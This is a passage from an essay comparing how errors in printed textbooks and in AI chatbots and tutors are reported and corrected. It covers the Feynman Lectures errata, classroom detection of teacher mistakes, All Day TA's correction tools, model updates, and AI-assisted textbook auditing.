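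Texas has also tried fining publishers. Education Week (1992) reported that in January 1992 the state fined them $647,000 for more than 3,700 errors in history textbooks that were up for adoption, including one that had the Emancipation Proclamation taking effect in 1963 instead of 1863. Later that year the state fined publishers again for mistakes in 27 new editions that the publishers had certified as error-free.

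### How long known errors survive

*The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a celebrated textbook from the 1960s, contained an error about electric charges inside a conductor. A student named Beulah Cox relied on it in an exam and lost points. Feynman wrote to her in 1975 that her instructor was right and the book was wrong, adding "And you goofed, too, for believing me." The physicist Kip Thorne quotes the letter in his preface to a later edition and notes that Feynman also told the publisher that year about physics errors that were more than misprints.

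Caltech's *Errata for The Feynman Lectures on Physics* records that the 2005 edition corrected about 200 errors, including those on lists from the 1970s. Some mistakes Feynman knew about therefore stayed in print for roughly 30 years.

That edition still contained errors. In *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, Hartl recalls that after he helped fix the known errors, enthusiastic readers found "an enormous number of new errors". Gottlieb (2025), in *Errata for The Feynman Lectures on Physics Volume I*, was still listing newly reported errors about 60 years after the book first appeared. This is hard to reconcile with No More Marking's view that a textbook in its second edition probably has almost no errors, although a long physics course has more room for errors than a set of practice questions.

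Publishers respond to error reports very differently. Marshall (2022), in *Error carried forward*, describes finding about 15 wrong answers in a new physics textbook, whose publisher quickly sent out a list of errata. He also found mistakes in a primary-school curriculum, which taught that the Earth's mantle is liquid and that Mars has no atmosphere. He reported them for about a year and a half before a manager at Pearson, which was taking over the materials, promised to pass them on. According to Wong, American science publishers dismissed the findings of Hubisz's reviewers or made empty promises. Raloff (2002) reported that Hubisz responded by putting the errors on a website so teachers could work around them without waiting for the publishers.

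Even when editors agree to a correction, students may wait years for the next edition. *Master event archive* lists 213 points that Abdullah, a medical student, raised about ten medical references. One book listed the murmur of a leaking aortic valve among those that occur as the heart contracts, but it occurs as the heart relaxes. Editors accepted that correction and many others, but the summary marks only eight of the 213 points as implemented, all in the online and e-book versions of a plastic surgery reference. These figures don't give a general rate of correction, because they come from one student's own record and many of the points are requests for extra detail rather than corrections of false statements.

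The longest-lived errors are probably those that publishers don't recognise as errors. An errata form doesn't help with these until someone who knows better fills it in. For example, many books explain that a wing produces lift because the air flowing over the top has further to travel and must speed up to meet the air from below. In the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, the engineer Holger Babinsky disproves this by filming pulses of smoke. The air above the wing passes the back edge well before the air below, so the two do not meet. Babinsky says the false explanation has been around for decades, and incorrect theories of lift are still in encyclopaedias and some textbooks, according to NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive*.

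### A mistake in front of a class

Teachers can get corrections within seconds. Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking points out that when a teacher makes a mistake, two or three students often look puzzled and raise their hands. A simple calculation shows how much the size of the class helps:

> chance that at least one pupil notices = 1 − (1 − detection rate)^(number of pupils)

Suppose each pupil has a 15% chance of noticing an error, about the rate at which learners reported the statistics chatbot's errors. A pupil alone with a chatbot will miss the error 85% of the time, but in a class of 30 there is a 99% chance that someone notices. If only a third of those who notice speak up, there is still a 79% chance that the teacher hears about it.

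The formula assumes that pupils notice errors independently, which is too optimistic. Pupils in the same class have had the same lessons and tend to share the same gaps, so they may easily catch a slip in arithmetic but unanimously accept a false definition. Some pupils will also be reluctant to contradict a teacher.

Students can also help correct a textbook. Education Week's *To Err is Common* (1985) describes how Rico DiPrete, a ninth-grade science teacher in Rhode Island, showed his students an error in their textbook and asked them to look for others. They found more than a dozen. One 14-year-old wrote to the publisher that the book called atoms basic particles that cannot be broken down, but later broke them down into protons, neutrons and electrons. An editor replied that some of the students' complaints were valid and promised to clarify this one in the next edition. The students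 could do this because they all had the same book.

### Four ways to correct a chatbot

The quickest correction happens within the conversation. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes how students often caught ChatGPT's wrong or contradictory answers and objected, after which it apologised and tried again. This may help the student who objected, but not reliably. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), disputing GPT-5's answers helped on one multiple-choice question, but on another, at a medium reasoning setting, the share of right answers fell from 80% to 67%. The next student to ask doesn't benefit unless the company later uses the conversation to improve the model.

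A student who doesn't question a language model's error will usually hear nothing more about it. Liu and colleagues note that teaching staff can recheck what they have said, while a language model generally corrects itself only when the user asks. For example, a teacher who realises after class that she gave the wrong formula can fix it in the next lesson. In the courses that Liu and colleagues studied, about 31% of conversations ended after a single exchange, so there was no later reply in which the model could correct an error.

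Many chatbots also have a button for flagging a bad answer. OpenAI uses conversations in which users reported factual errors to test new models. But other students and their teacher can't read these flags, as they can the entries on OpenStax's list.

In a course with its own AI tutor, the teacher may be able to correct the tutor's errors. All Day TA, for example, answers students' questions from material that their professor uploads. The economist Joshua Gans, who founded the company behind it with his colleague Kevin Bryan, writes in *Introducing All Day TA* that about 5,000 students used it in a pilot. In an essay on reliability, he writes that most of its mistakes came from errors or unclear passages in the professors' own content, so the company built a way for professors to correct them.

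According to All Day TA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a professor can read every question and answer, sort them by students' ratings, and replace a faulty file or add a note. The assistant can then use the new material for everyone on the course, which is an advantage over print because nobody has to wait for a new edition. These changes won't fix a mistake that the model makes by itself, though, and the company acknowledges occasional problems with calculations and derivations.

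Mistakes in AI answers are harder to find than to fix. Gans reports in *The Value of AI for Uneven Work* that 250 business students asked 8,224 questions in one course before the semester was over. At one minute each, reading the answers would take 137 hours. Sorting them by rating reduces the reading, but a student who believed a false answer has no reason to rate it badly. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors read every message. That is practical in a small trial but gives up much of the saving that makes an AI tutor attractive.

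Some professors told Gans that they didn't want the assistant to be perfect, because students would stop paying attention. He asks them why they don't "adopt a textbook that is known to have errors in it". Hardly anyone would choose a book for that reason. DiPrete comes closest, since he kept using the faulty science book and called its mistakes "almost a godsend" because they taught students to question experts. But students don't learn this from errors they never discover, and DiPrete had told his class that the errors were there, so everyone could look for them together.

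Gans thinks the best error rate is above zero, because an assistant that refuses every question it might get wrong answers fewer questions. He has a commercial interest in professors accepting some errors, and he gives no count to support his claim about where most errors come from.

Finally, the company can update the model, which can correct more errors for more readers at once than any publisher could. In *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered the same 26 questions about graphs of motion. The average score rose from 43% with GPT-4 to 84% with GPT-5. On one question, GPT-4 was right in 1.6% of attempts and GPT-5 was right every time.

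On another question, however, the share of right answers fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs among the answer options. A teacher who had tested that question on GPT-4 could not have foreseen the drop. Book revisions can introduce errors too, as Hubisz's reviewers found, but a teacher can compare two editions line by line. An update also doesn't reach students who have already learned the wrong answer from the old model, whereas earlier readers of a book can use an erratum to find the exact sentence to correct.

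### How many reported AI errors are fixed

There appears to be no published figure for the share of students' error reports that chatbot companies resolve, and All Day TA doesn't give one. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's test of its revised GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations where users had reported a factual error, in which factual errors fell by roughly 60%. This suggests that many reported errors go away, but the share fixed could differ from 60% because the revised model could also add new errors in the same conversations.

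Asking chatbots the same question before and after a correction would be a better measure. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began something similar in February 2026. Just before it publishes an article, it puts the claim to several chatbots, partly to learn how its fact checks affect the answers people get. The first answers contained multiple errors. Researchers could do the same with mistakes that students report, and count how many are gone after a month or a year.

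### Shared errors and scattered errors

A textbook error reaches every reader in the same form, while a chatbot may make a different mistake with each student. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 students each study the same 100 ideas. A textbook gets one idea wrong, and a chatbot gets each idea wrong 1% of the time, at random. Either way, the average student reads one wrong explanation. If 15% of students notice an error and 2% of those report it, there will be three reports in either case.

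| | Textbook error | Chatbot errors at random | Same chatbot error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations read | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ideas affected | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Reports | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong explanations covered by the reports | 1,000 | About 30 | 1,000 |

The three reports about the book all identify the same sentence, and correcting it helps everyone who uses the book. With the chatbot, three reports will probably concern different ideas, each of which it explained wrongly to about ten students. Because the chatbot explains those ideas correctly 99% of the time, there may be nothing specific to correct, so the company has to lower the chatbot's overall error rate.

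An error in material the whole class uses is easier to correct once somebody has found it, because the teacher can correct it on the board in a minute. No teacher can do that for errors in 30 private conversations with an AI. But if nobody finds it, the shared error is worse, because every pupil believes the same false thing. When the errors differ between pupils, those who compare notes will disagree and may work out who is right.

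For a pupil studying alone, scattered errors are riskier than shared ones. Another reader of the same textbook may report a mistake and get it corrected, but a mistake in a private chat can be caught only by the one person who saw it. The pupil can, however, ask the same question again, and if the error was random, the answer will often be different.

Shared errors do more damage to public knowledge than unrelated ones, which are much less likely to become widely believed. People who all learned the same false account of how wings work will repeat it to one another, and some will write the next textbook.

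Some chatbot errors recur, however, as GPT-5.1's wrong answers to physics questions did. In the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found several mistakes that recurred across students, including 14 faulty messages about a single chi-squared calculation. An error like this is as easy to fix as a textbook error if someone collects the answers and sees the pattern, as the Munich researchers did. If nobody does, it has the disadvantages of both sources, because it reaches many people in the same form and each of them sees it in private.

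### Using AI to correct books

AI can also speed up the correction of printed textbooks. Dumitran, Dumitran and Ștefan built AI Textbook Auditor, which uses several language-model agents to look for factual, technical and language errors in a textbook. Another agent filters out false alarms, and a person reviews each remaining finding before anyone edits the book. Because a person reviews the findings, a false alarm that gets through the filter only wastes some effort. Anand makes the same argument for the smaller check of an Indian history textbook.

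The system found a faulty program in a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook that was already in use. The program searches a list for a number and prints that the number exists whether or not it is there. A student who ran it with a number missing from the list would have caught the error immediately, but apparently nobody had corrected it before publication.

Such a tool would be most useful before printing, when a correction costs almost nothing. It could also give publishers evidence about errors that readers have reported for years. But Feynman's publisher had a letter from the author himself, and Marshall's school had a list from a physics teacher, so something other than finding the errors delayed those corrections.
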